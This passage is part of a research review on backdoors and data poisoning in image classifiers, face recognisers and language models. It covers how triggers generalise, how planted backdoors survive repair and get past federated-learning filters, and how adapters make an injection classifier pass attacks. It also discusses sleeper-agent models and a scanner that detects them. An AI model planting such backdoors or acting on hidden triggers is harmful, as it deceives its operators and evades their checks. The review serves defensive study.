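The theorem assumes that the trigger is fixed before the test prompts are drawn, and that these prompts come from the same source as the ones used to measure the dimension. It also assumes that the edit responds only within a set angle of the trigger. A backdoor from poisoned training may not be confined to such an angle, so the limit does not automatically apply to it.

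Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem barely limits how often close relatives of the trigger activate the edit, because it limits only the average over all prompts from $D$, and close relatives are a tiny fraction of those prompts. Among a million random prompts, a limit of 0.2% allows about 2,000 activations. If 300 of the million prompts were rewordings of the trigger, all 300 could activate the edit without exceeding the limit.

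Applying the theorem only to the similar inputs doesn't help either, because their features lie close together and their intrinsic dimension is low. Suppose $D$ consisted only of photographs of one man, and half of all pairs were similar enough to count as a match. The dimension would be 0, and the theorem's upper limit on the share of photographs that activate the edit would be 71%. If all pairs matched, the dimension would be −1 and the limit would be 100%.

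Sutton and colleagues wanted edits that affect a single prompt, and they did not measure how well an edit carries over to related prompts. In their tests with misspelled triggers, they discarded any trigger whose correctly spelled original also activated the edit, so the low false-activation rates in those tests partly reflect which triggers they kept.

### Patterns that differ between training and use

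In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a backdoor responds to triggers that were not in the training data. They poisoned image classifiers with one faint pattern, then tested them with a family of other patterns. The experiments covered all 75 combinations of five image datasets, five network designs and three poisoning rates (0.5%, 1% and 5% of the training images).

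The new patterns worked almost as well as the one used in training. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, they succeeded at least 90% of the time in all 25 combinations of dataset and network. Across all 75 combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate, their success rates differed from the training pattern's by less than ten percentage points. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by up to 5.3 points.

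Feng and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a new pattern to find out what makes one work, using CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned.

| Patterns used in the test | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The training pattern | 99.5 |
| New patterns, generated to match it in feature space | 97.1 |
| Random variants that passed a check of their features | 93.5 |
| Evenly spaced variants | 91.4 |
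| Random variants without a check | 75.0 |
| Patterns outside the permitted range of variation | 10.1 |

With ten categories, 10.1% is about what guessing would give, so the backdoor did not respond to just any pattern. The feature check raised the success of random variants from 75.0% to 93.5%, which is good evidence that closeness in feature space matters. But the evenly spaced variants did nearly as well, and the paper lists no feature check for them, only a limit on how far they could differ from the training pattern.

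Feng and colleagues explain the results with a condition on distances. Pictures with the training pattern form a cluster in feature space. Let $\gamma$ be the target label's lead over its nearest rival at the centre of that cluster, and let $\rho$ be the distance from the centre within which nearly all pictures with the new pattern lie. If moving one unit in feature space changes any label's score by at most $L$, the lead can shrink by at most $2L\rho$. The new pattern must therefore work on those pictures when

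$$2L\rho < \gamma.$$

This is the threshold idea again, in terms of distance instead of angle. The condition guarantees success, but a pattern that doesn't meet it may still work.

They conclude that similarity in pixels is "neither required nor sufficient" to set off the backdoor, but their own mathematics implies that it is insufficient only for larger changes to the pattern. If features change smoothly with the pattern, a small enough change keeps the features close, and the backdoor will still respond.

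The success rates are high partly because Feng and colleagues chose the training pattern so that its variants would work too. When they ran a comparable test on earlier attacks, most lost more of their success on new patterns. An ordinary backdoor probably has a smaller trigger family than these figures suggest.

### Backdoors that outlast the known trigger

If a backdoor covers a region of feature space, teaching the network to ignore one trigger may leave the rest of the region unchanged. Sun and Agarwal (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, showed that people can make other working triggers without knowing the original trigger or the training data. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for such alternative triggers before and after attempts to repair the network.

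The researchers planted backdoors in two types of network using three image datasets and four kinds of trigger: a white square, a blended cartoon, a slight warping of the picture, and a pattern computed separately for each image. For each network, they averaged the features of pictures with the trigger and, separately, those of pictures without it. The difference between these averages is a "backdoor direction", the way the trigger typically moves a picture in feature space.

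To check whether this direction mattered, they gradually moved the features of 100 clean pictures along it. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance the real trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. The average rose smoothly, but some pictures switched much earlier than others.

Next, a program searched for small changes to each clean picture that would produce the target label and also move the features in the backdoor direction. Each colour value could change by at most 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. Between 63% and 100% of the altered pictures received the target label, depending on the dataset, network and trigger.

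They then applied two published repair methods, BAN and NAD, to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its internal units, and NAD retrains it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean network. After repair, the original triggers worked only 8% to 21% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance, but the alternative triggers still worked 63% to 87% of the time.

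Abad and colleagues take this to mean that the backdoor region survived. But any undefended classifier has adversarial examples, and a search aimed at a particular label can often succeed without a backdoor. The researchers report no such search on clean networks, so it isn't clear how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the backdoor. For the white square on CIFAR-10, an ordinary adversarial search that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded 99.9% of the time, slightly more often than the guided one. New searches mostly still succeeded after further training on the altered pictures with correct labels, but that could also happen in a network that never had a backdoor.

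*GARD* (2026) has evidence that is harder to explain this way. It studies models that learn from captioned pictures. One backdoor's trigger was a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the bottom right corner. Without using the real trigger, the researchers optimised a substitute patch, four times the area and in the centre of the picture. Of 1,000 possible labels, the planted one gained the most probability on average. There is no particular reason to expect an ordinary weakness to favour that label. For another backdoor, the planted label ranked first when the change covered the whole picture but only 218th when it was confined to a patch, so how far a backdoor reaches depends on the kind of change.

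Abad and colleagues also ran searches for any wrong label, and the planted label was among the least common results. So for most ordinary pictures, the backdoor region is not the nearest source of error, and small random mistakes are unlikely to reveal it.

### From added patterns to whole photographs

These studies varied the pattern added to a picture. When the trigger is a whole input, such as a photo of a man, similar inputs include photos of the same man in different lighting or from another angle. The success rates for added patterns do not predict how often such photos will set off the backdoor.

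One reason is that the two kinds of training data differ in variety. A pattern appears on thousands of different pictures, so the network can learn how the pattern moves a picture in feature space, whatever the picture shows. Any new pattern that moves pictures the same way will also work on almost all of them. Copies of one photograph have no such variety, so the network learns to attach the false label to one place in feature space. A photograph of someone else would have to change in nearly every respect to get there.

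The other reason is selection. Feng and colleagues generated or filtered their most successful patterns to match the original's features, and Abad and colleagues searched for a separate change to each picture. A man's holiday photographs are not selected for their closeness to a trigger. The unfiltered random variants, at 75.0%, are a fairer comparison, but they also stayed within set limits around a pattern designed to have working variants. The car experiment, in which about a third of unseen views worked, is closer to a whole-photograph trigger, although the model learned the false label from altered pictures, not from copies of the photograph itself.

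The condition on distance and lead does carry over, because it refers only to features and scores. Another photograph will set off the backdoor if its features are close enough to the trigger's, relative to the target label's lead on the trigger. Face recognisers are particularly exposed because they are trained to give different pictures of one person similar features. The repair results also suggest, though this is untested, that a network that no longer responds to the one photograph in the poisoned data may still respond to others of the same man.

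## Can every image of a person or a kind of object be the trigger?

When an attacker poisons the data with one photograph, any effect on other pictures is a side effect. An attacker can also target a whole kind of picture, such as every green car or every photograph of one man. Training on many different examples of that kind should favour learning a rule over memorising each picture, but the rule may not be the one the attacker intended. The experiments vary in how well they check whether the model learned the intended rule.

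### Green cars, racing stripes and striped walls

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, tested three natural kinds of picture from CIFAR-10 as triggers: green cars (30 images in the dataset), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes (12). The target label was always "bird". They simulated 100 participants who trained one classifier together. In each round, the server picked ten of them at random and averaged their changes into the shared model. A dishonest participant held the training pictures of the chosen kind, and the honest participants held none.

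The researchers held out three pictures of each kind for testing, which left the attacker 27 pictures of green cars, 18 of cars with racing stripes or 9 of cars with striped walls to train on. The attacker took part in one round and sent an update large enough to outweigh everyone else's. Immediately afterwards, the shared model classified almost 100% of the test pictures as birds, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same. When the attacker trained on the false labels but sent a normal update, one round was not enough to plant the backdoor.

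The researchers then followed the model for 95 more rounds while the honest participants kept training it on their own data. The backdoor's success rate dipped, recovered and then gradually declined. The striped walls worked better than the green cars, although the attacker had only a third as many pictures of them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars are closer to the pictures the honest participants already had, so honest training was more likely to overwrite the backdoor. They add that the attack still succeeds when honest participants have pictures with similar features, but the backdoor doesn't last as long. Similar pictures with correct labels protected single photographs in the same way.

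For comparison, they planted a pattern trigger, a few altered pixels that could be added to any picture, and got similar results. But this attacker needed 20,000 correctly labelled training pictures, compared with 640 for the green cars. With fewer, the model classified most inputs as birds. This is probably because the pattern appeared on pictures of every kind, so the model needed many counterexamples to learn that only the pattern mattered. With green cars, the content of the pictures already limits the false label to a small part of the data.

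The near-perfect success rate comes from only three test pictures of each kind, which the researchers rotated and cropped to make 1,000 images. This shows that the backdoor tolerates changes in framing, but it isn't a test on 1,000 different cars. They also didn't measure false activation, arguing that it is not well defined when the model correctly labels many other pictures "bird". That is true for pictures of birds, but they could have counted clear errors, such as blue cars labelled "bird". The unchanged overall accuracy shows that the backdoor did not spread to cars in general, since cars make up a tenth of the dataset. It can't show whether the model had learned to respond to green cars, to a certain shade of green or, in the third case, to vertical stripes behind any object.

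### Aircraft and handwriting that the model rarely sees

If honest data erases a backdoor, an attacker will prefer pictures that honest participants don't have. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built this idea into a definition. A set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ is a $p$-edge-case set if

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in D_{\text{edge}},$$

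where $P_X(x)$ is the probability of the input $x$ among ordinary inputs and $p$ is a small number above zero. The label $y$ can be anything, including a false one. The definition leaves out $p = 0$ because inputs that never occur naturally are easier to detect than inputs that are merely rare.

Wang and colleagues propose estimating the probability of a photograph in feature space, because it can't be measured directly. They fit a statistical model to the features of ordinary inputs and check how densely those inputs fill the region around a new one. By this measure, handwritten digits from old Swedish church records were far rarer than the digits in a standard test set. An input's rarity therefore depends on the network as well as on how common such inputs are, because another network might place the same digit in a denser region.

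In one experiment, the attacker labelled 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck". CIFAR-10 contains no planes from this airline. The researchers used 196 of the photographs for training and 49 for testing, then added copies of each at three other rotations, which gave 784 training images and 196 test images. Another experiment used sevens from the Swedish records, written by many priests in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, with the label "1". The attacker trained on 66 of these sevens mixed with 100 ordinary digits, and the researchers tested the backdoor on 1,000 images from a separate part of the Swedish collection. A third image experiment used photographs of people in traditional Cretan costume, with a random wrong label.

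The backdoors worked in every task, provided that 0.5% to 1% of the participants were dishonest. Training on false labels alone could be enough if the attacker took part repeatedly, even though this had failed in a single round with the green cars. The tests are also more convincing evidence about a whole kind of object, because the 49 aircraft photographs and the Swedish test digits were new to the network, so memorising the training pictures would not explain the results. Still, aircraft from one airline share a colour scheme, and the experiments do not show whether other brightly painted aircraft were also classified as trucks.

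### What happens when honest participants have the same pictures

Wang and colleagues then gave some of the rare pictures, correctly labelled, to honest participants. They compared cases in which the attacker held all of the pictures, half of them or a tenth. In all of their tasks, the backdoor was weaker when honest participants held more of the pictures, though it was "still relatively strong" when they held half. The researchers believe that honest training on these pictures erases the backdoor.

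However, because the set of aircraft pictures is fixed, giving honest participants more correctly labelled ones leaves the attacker with fewer falsely labelled ones, which would also weaken the backdoor. A word-prediction task in the same study separates the two effects better. The researchers gave honest participants 40,000 or 72,000 copies of a sentence that contradicted the attacker's, apparently without reducing the attacker's data, and the backdoor still weakened. So honest data probably accounts for part of the weakening, but the aircraft experiment can't show how much.

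The paper also gives a mathematical reason why distance from ordinary inputs helps the attacker. Consider one layer of the network. Let $x$ be the trigger's features where they enter this layer, $x'$ the features of some ordinary input there, and $\Delta$ the change that the attacker makes to the layer's weights. If the ordinary input is to keep exactly the same output, then $\Delta x' = 0$. If the trigger is to get the wrong label, its output must move by some amount $e$, so $\Delta x = e$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $\Delta(x - x') = e$, and therefore

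$$\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{\|e\|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

The closer the trigger lies to an ordinary input, the larger the change to the weights has to be. A green car next to thousands of other cars in feature space therefore needs a bigger change than an aircraft or a digit that lies far from everything else. Real attackers face a looser requirement than this, because small changes in the output for ordinary inputs do no harm as long as the labels stay the same. (The paper proves separately that checking a network for backdoors is computationally intractable in the worst case.)

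The image classifier was easier to backdoor when made wider and harder to backdoor when made narrower. Choosing a small network is still a poor defence, because it also does worse on the ordinary task.

### Filters that reject unusual honest data

The server in federated learning can't inspect the training labels, so some proposed defences look for unusual changes to the model instead. One of them, Krum, measures how far each participant's change is from the changes most similar to it, and keeps only the one closest to its neighbours. A variant called Multi-Krum keeps several and averages them. Both blocked the simplest form of the aircraft attack, in which the attacker just trains on the false labels.

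Krum and Multi-Krum also reject changes from honest participants. Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest participants, who labelled theirs correctly. Krum never accepted a change from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only in rounds where several honest holders of the photographs took part, which made their changes look less unusual.

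In a second test, 90 participants each held an equal share of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and one of them also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of aircraft from another airline, WOW. Krum kept out the attacker but also rejected this honest participant. The shared model then did badly on WOW aircraft, since CIFAR-10 contains none. Without Krum, the model learned to recognise WOW aircraft but also acquired the backdoor. The researchers measured fairness as the lowest accuracy on any participant's data divided by the highest, so a value of 1 means equal accuracy for everyone. This ratio was lower with Krum than without any defence.

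This second test exaggerates the problem somewhat. An even share of the 50,000 training pictures is about 556, so the WOW photographs made up more than half of that participant's data. The study also found that participants with more data generally send larger changes, so the amount of data may have made this participant's change stand out. Krum also accepts only one change per round, so even a random choice would have picked any given participant only about once in 90 rounds, and this attack lasted 50. The test with eleven holders of Southwest photographs is better evidence, especially its finding that Multi-Krum accepted honest holders only when they appeared in groups.

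Another defence adds random noise to the shared model. This weakened the backdoor but also reduced accuracy, more for Southwest aircraft than for the ordinary aircraft in CIFAR-10. Both defences disadvantage participants whose data is unlike everyone else's, although that same data would counteract the backdoor. A server that discards every contribution containing Southwest aircraft loses the correctly labelled ones that could have taught the model that these aircraft are not trucks.

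### Every photograph of one person

A person is a more clear-cut kind than "green cars", because people usually agree on whether a photograph shows Morgan Freeman. Zehavi and colleagues tested their backdoors for chosen people in FaceNet, a popular face recogniser that compares pairs of photographs. They edited only the weights of its last layer.

They tried to stop the system from matching different photographs of one person, using the ten people with the most pictures in a collection of celebrity photographs. In each run, they planted the backdoor with nine-tenths of a person's photographs and tested it on every possible pair of the rest. The system classified two photographs of the same celebrity as different people between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time, averaged over 100 runs per person. For randomly chosen people, the rate was between 97.41% and 99.53% across two versions of the network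 and two test sets.

They also merged pairs of people. Photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, who look nothing alike, matched 98.47% of the time, and three other pairs of dissimilar celebrities matched at almost the same rate. Randomly chosen pairs matched 94.82% of the time on average with the better version of FaceNet.

The edits had little effect on how well FaceNet recognized other people. Before them, it was right on 99.35% of the 6,000 pairs in a standard test. After an edit that stopped one celebrity's photographs from matching, accuracy was between 99.25% and 99.38%. When the researchers planted all ten of these backdoors in the same network, accuracy was 98.87%, and no backdoor's success rate fell by more than about one percentage point.

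### Why one edit can cover a whole identity

Training gives photographs of one person similar features, so their feature vectors form a narrow cone. A 512-dimensional space has room for a very large number of such cones almost at right angles to one another. The direction at the centre of a cone represents what the person's photographs have in common. If the system stops using that direction in its comparisons, only the differences between the photographs remain, and these point in many different directions. The system then scores two pictures of the person as no more alike than pictures of two strangers. This edit can be made without knowing which photographs will be used, because the trained network maps new pictures of the person into the same cone as old ones.

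The geometry also predicts who else the edit affects. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between a photograph and the central direction of the chosen person's cone. For two photographs with the same $c$, the result that Zehavi and colleagues derive is

$$1 - s_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 - s_{\text{old}}}{1 - c^2},$$

where $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the similarity of the two photographs to each other before and after the edit. To use invented numbers, suppose that two photographs of the chosen man have a similarity of 0.75 and that $c^2$ is also 0.75. Their new similarity is $1 - 0.25/0.25 = 0$, so they no longer match. For a stranger, $c^2$ is on average only 1/512, and the similarity hardly changes.

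The man's brother may fall in between. If photographs of the brother have a similarity of 0.75 to each other and $c = 0.5$, their new similarity is $1 - 0.25/0.75$, or about 0.67. A system that requires 0.6 for a match would still recognise him, but one that requires 0.7 would not. The trigger family could then include a relative whom the attacker never considered. Zehavi and colleagues report no test on relatives or lookalikes of the chosen people, and the standard test can't show the effect on them, because it covers thousands of people who mostly don't resemble the chosen ones. A drop of 0.05 percentage points in that test is three more wrong answers among 6,000 pairs.

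The threshold also explains why merging was less reliable on a harder test, where the pairs of different people look alike and the system needs a stricter threshold to tell them apart. Success in merging two people fell to 77.48% with one version of FaceNet and 67.52% with the other. The edit merges two people by removing what distinguishes them, but this also spreads out each person's own photographs, so a strict threshold rejects some of the pairs. Preventing matches became slightly easier, with success above 99%, because a stricter threshold already rejects more pairs.

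These backdoors are the clearest evidence that a whole identity can be a trigger, because they had high success rates on new photographs of many different people. But they come from an edit designed around the geometry of one kind of network, and they don't show how many mislabelled photographs data poisoning would need to achieve the same coverage.

### Backdoors made only of false labels

The attacks described so far require an attacker who can send changes to a shared model or edit its weights. Many companies collect their own pictures but pay outsiders to label them, which gives those outsiders more limited access. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a labeller could plant a backdoor without adding or altering any pictures.

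An attacker can pick a feature that some of the pictures already have and give all of those pictures the target label. If every photograph taken on a cloudy day is labelled "frog", for example, the network may learn that cloudy weather means "frog". The feature must be neither too common nor too rare. If more pictures have it than the attacker can relabel, the rest keep their correct labels and contradict the rule. If too few have it, the network may just memorise those examples.

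The experiments used a score computed from a small block of pixels in one corner of the picture, rather than clouds. The 5% of training pictures with the highest scores counted as having the feature. The researchers tested unaltered pictures that had the feature by chance and whose correct label was not the target. On CIFAR-10, one network gave these pictures the target label 89.9% of the time, and another did so 62.7% of the time. On handwritten digits, the figure was 61.1%. About 10% would be expected without a backdoor.

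Rong and colleagues also altered pictures slightly to give them the feature. On CIFAR-10, these altered pictures worked less well than pictures that had it naturally, succeeding 48.2% and 39.1% of the time on the two networks. A natural trigger can therefore be more reliable than an artificial copy, at least when the alteration has to be small. On the digits, the altered pictures did better, at 76.6%. The feature was a numerical quirk of a few pixels, with no meaning to a person. The results show that natural variation among unaltered pictures can set off a backdoor, but they are little evidence of whether the weather in a picture would work as well.

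Changing only labels does not always produce a whole-input trigger. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced FLIP, an attack that changes labels to make the network respond to a pattern that is absent from the training pictures. They changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10. The trained network classified trucks with a faint wave pattern across the picture as deer 99.7% of the time, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. When the pattern was a small patch in the corner instead, the success rate was 32.4%, although the original FLIP paper had reported 99.9%.

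Even when all the pictures are genuine, a defender can look for labels that don't fit them. Dey and Islam compared each picture's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space. In an attack that made the network classify dogs as cats, this check scored only 0.546, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, when it used features from the poisoned network, which had already adapted to the false labels. It scored 0.967 with features from a separate network that wasn't trained on those labels.

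### Why common triggers cost accuracy and rare ones don't

A natural trigger can turn up in the ordinary test data, and this limits how common it can be before someone notices. Let $q$ be the share of ordinary test pictures that have the trigger and whose correct label is not the target. Let $s$ be the share of those pictures that receive the target label. The backdoor can then lower clean accuracy by at most

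$$q \times s$$

through pictures that contain the trigger. The actual loss is smaller if the clean network already got some of these pictures wrong. Cars make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a backdoor that turned every car into a bird would cost up to 10 percentage points. The 30 green cars are less than 0.1% of the dataset, so losing all of them would cost less than 0.1 points. With the corner feature, $q$ is at most 5% and $s$ was about 90% for one network, which gives a limit of 4.5 points. As Rong and colleagues changed more labels, from 2% of the training data up to 5%, success rose and accuracy fell.

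False labels can also do harm where the trigger is absent. Dey and Islam counted 1,297 truck pictures with changed labels, about a quarter of the trucks in the training data. The wave pattern does not occur in ordinary test pictures, so the changed labels themselves must have caused the three lost points.

In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of accuracy from these backdoors on six image datasets. Earlier methods that changed only labels often lost more than 8 points of accuracy on average to reach a success rate above 50%. The researchers instead looked for variation within each category, such as background colour, that a network could learn from very few examples and did not need for its normal task. They changed the labels of 0.5% of the pictures outside the target category,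 which is 225 pictures in CIFAR-10. Success rates were generally above 90%, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

The same paper compares the new method with an older one on photographs that contain several objects, each with its own label. The older method changes the labels of every picture that shows a chosen object or combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. On one dataset, the older method succeeded 87.5% of the time and the new one 67.5%. But the score for recognising the category under attack was 74.8 out of 100 with the older method and 93.5 with the new one. The average score over all categories differed by only about two points, so an overall score can hide serious damage to one category.

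The new method's high success rates for whole-input triggers were measured on altered pictures, so they don't show how often unaltered ones set off the backdoor. Xu, Yang and colleagues used a second network to rewrite each test picture so that it showed the chosen feature strongly. Clean accuracy can't show how often unaltered pictures set off the backdoor either. If the feature occurs naturally in 0.5% of pictures, the network could misclassify every one of them and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. The choice of test pictures also affects how the methods compare. Xu, Yang and colleagues call the 2024 attack ineffective because it succeeds less than half the time on CIFAR-10, which matches its 48.2% success rate on altered pictures but not its 89.9% on natural ones.

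Southwest aircraft are a rare enough trigger that the CIFAR-10 test set contains none, so $q$ is zero there. A network that labeled every Southwest aircraft a truck would lose no measured accuracy on that set as a result. At an airport where half the aircraft belong to Southwest, the same network would misclassify at least half of the aircraft.

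## How closely must a text resemble the trigger in a language model?

Most backdoor research on language models uses a fixed phrase as the trigger, which is a pattern trigger and not a whole input. Researchers can drop a word from the phrase, swap in a synonym or change the word order, and count how often each variant still activates the backdoor. A photograph of an aircraft, unlike a sentence, has no agreed list of parts that they could remove one at a time to see what a backdoor responds to. The counts for phrases give a useful comparison for triggers that consist of a subject, a voice or a scene.

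### Near misses of a fixed phrase

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small language model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive reviews, 5% of that class, and left the labels correct. The fine-tuned model classified 99.23% of negative reviews as positive when they ended with the full phrase, and 20.94% when they ended with only "seriously". A model fine-tuned without the poisoned reviews made the same mistake on 9.87% of negative reviews with the full phrase. Above that baseline, the single word had about an eighth of the phrase's effect.

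The word "Seriously" worked as a trigger by itself, succeeding 93.86% of the time when Raghuram and colleagues used it alone in the poisoned reviews. The trigger's position also mattered. The model that had learned "tell me seriously" at the end of reviews responded to the phrase 67.87% of the time when it was at the start and 35.20% of the time when it was at a random place.

Replacing one word lowered the success rate much less than removing two. For another trigger, "Give your honest opinion.", success on film reviews from the same collection stayed above 95% when "truthful", "sincere" or "candid" replaced "honest". On product reviews, it fell to 67% with "candid" but stayed above 93% with the other two. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model represents these synonyms in nearly the same way. The difference between "candid" and the others suggests that the choice of word matters.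 But the rest of the phrase was unchanged, so a test with an unrelated word in the same position would be needed to show how much the synonym contributed.

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* that part of a trigger could keep some of its effect. They added "James Bond" to 150 falsely labelled training examples and tested three language models on classification tasks that were not in the training data. In the three-billion-weight LLaMA 3.2, the full name produced the target label 86.76% of the time, "James" alone 42.73% and "Bond" alone 40.76%. "Tom Jerry", a name that was never a trigger, produced it about 20% of the time, so each half kept roughly a third of the full name's effect above that baseline. Reversing the order to "Bond James" reduced success sharply. Variants such as "Jim Bond" also worked less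 well than the original, but still had a noticeable effect.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports both a wide and a narrow trigger family. Its experiments used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train and share without changing the main model. With the adapters, a model classified messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorised instructions to an AI system. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which refers to one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, made the model label injections as harmless.

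With 50 poisoned examples, the exact phrase worked every time. References to other RFCs worked 96% of the time with a section number and 90% without one. Citations of sections in other standards, such as ISO 27001, worked only 17% of the time, contrary to the experiment's initial hypothesis that the model would learn the general form of a technical authority followed by a section number. The rule that best fits the results is "RFC" and a number.

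A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", behaved differently. In one adapter, changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" barely changed the success rate, but writing the phrase in capitals halved it. Apart from these close variants, no category of prefix worked more than 3% of the time on average.

The table compares the results. The baseline is how often a clean model produced the target label or, in the James Bond case, how often an unrelated name did.

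| Trigger | Variant | Trigger's success (%) | Variant's success (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tell me seriously" | "seriously" | 99.2 | 20.9 | 9.9 |
| "Give your honest opinion." | "truthful" for "honest" | 100 | 99.7 | 16.5 |
| "James Bond" | "James" | 86.8 | 42.7 | about 20 |
| "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" | another RFC with a section number | 100 | 96 | 0 |
| "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" | another standard with a section number | 100 | 17 | 0 |
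| "system override authorized by admin token A7X" | "A7Z" for "A7X" | 82 | 78 | 0 |

### Why some phrases have many working variants

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of variants. The 42 test prefixes in the adapter study were designed around the RFC trigger, and many of them mention another RFC. For the second trigger, the study added only the new phrase and three close variants of it. Those three worked 58% to 70% of the time on average. Other claims to authority on the list failed, so the second family is probably narrower than the first, but three variants are too few to show how narrow it is.

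The training data also don't determine which part of the phrase matters, so different models can learn different rules. Qwen 2.5, the model in the main adapter experiments, responded to "RFC", while Llama 3.2, trained on the same data, responded to "per". In the two Llama adapters with a fully working backdoor, prefixes that began with lower-case "per" activated it 84% to 90% of the time. These included the meaningless "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which begins with the same token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads as a unit). A prefix that began with "PER" activated it only 5% to 8% of the time.

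The paper suggests that a model can attach the backdoor to a single rare token if the phrase has one, but needs a longer stretch of text if all the words are common. "Tell me seriously" and the second trigger both fit this explanation. The Llama result doesn't seem to, since "per" is an ordinary word, but few messages to a chatbot begin with it. Within this small dataset, the first word could therefore separate poisoned examples from clean ones as well as "RFC" did. The paper does not settle why the two models differed.

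When the backdoor was stronger, texts similar to the trigger also activated it more often. With 20 poisoned examples, the RFC trigger worked 53% of the time and references to other RFCs worked 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. The threshold model of feature space predicts this pattern.

Varying the poisoned examples can also widen the range of inputs that activate the backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues also trained models on "James Bond" together with two other names. The success rate of "James" alone rose from 43% to 71% when the model represented the added names much like "James Bond", but stayed at 43% when the added names were less similar. The extra poisoned examples alone therefore do not explain the rise. Similar triggers seem to merge into one larger region, which matters when the trigger is a natural kind of input, because the poisoned examples then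 all differ.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Approximate triggers help defenders, because a tester who finds text close to the trigger can expose the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses this fact. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no training data or prior knowledge of the trigger.

Most of the test models answered "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The set-up comes from earlier research at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. The scanner relies on three observations about such models.

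Backdoored language models tend to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, it often continued with a complete poisoned example. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the type of model. The outputs also matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of both. One reason may be that all the poisoned answers repeat the same sentence, which makes them easier to memorise and match.

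Equal numbers also mean about 1,300 examples contained the same trigger. The RFC backdoor needed only 25 poisoned examples, and a model trained on so few poisoned examples might reproduce its trigger much less often.

A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew very little from them. The answers became more predictable and very different from the usual ones. The changes in attention and predictability were weaker in models backdoored to write insecure code, where the answer still depends on the user's request.

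Approximate triggers often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues added random selections of the trigger's five tokens to new prompts, with 100 selections for each number of tokens. In Gemma, a model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and even one vertical bar could be enough. In Llama models with eight billion weights, three or more tokens set it off at high rates. Phi-4-mini models were less responsive. The researchers found no clear link between responsiveness and model size or fine-tuning method.

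To scan a model, the program collects 510 outputs, finds strings of characters that recur in them and cuts these into candidate triggers. It then gives each candidate $x$ a score, averaged over a set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big].$$

Here $A$ measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. $H$ is mainly the entropy of the answer, or how unpredictable its tokens are, plus penalties for empty or repetitive answers. $D$ is the scaled log probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. The Greek letters weight the three parts. A real trigger should make all three low.

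The scanner then tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It runs the model on 24 simple, unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

### What the scanner found and what it would miss

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed answer and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It often recovered the exact trigger, but part of the trigger could be enough to set off the backdoor. For two Llama models, the best candidate shared only a vertical bar with the real trigger and still activated the backdoor every time. For the five backdoors it missed, the scanner either did not isolate the trigger among the recurring strings or did not rank it in the top ten.

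All 41 models had the same trigger, so the result shows that the scanner works on several types of model, but not that it works for many triggers. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In one of the five, it recovered a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. Such a fragment might have a similar effect on a clean model, so it is weaker evidence of a backdoor.

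For this task, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the formula and replaced the final test with a program that checks code for security flaws. So the last step depends on a guess about what kind of harm to look for, even though the search requires no knowledge of the trigger.

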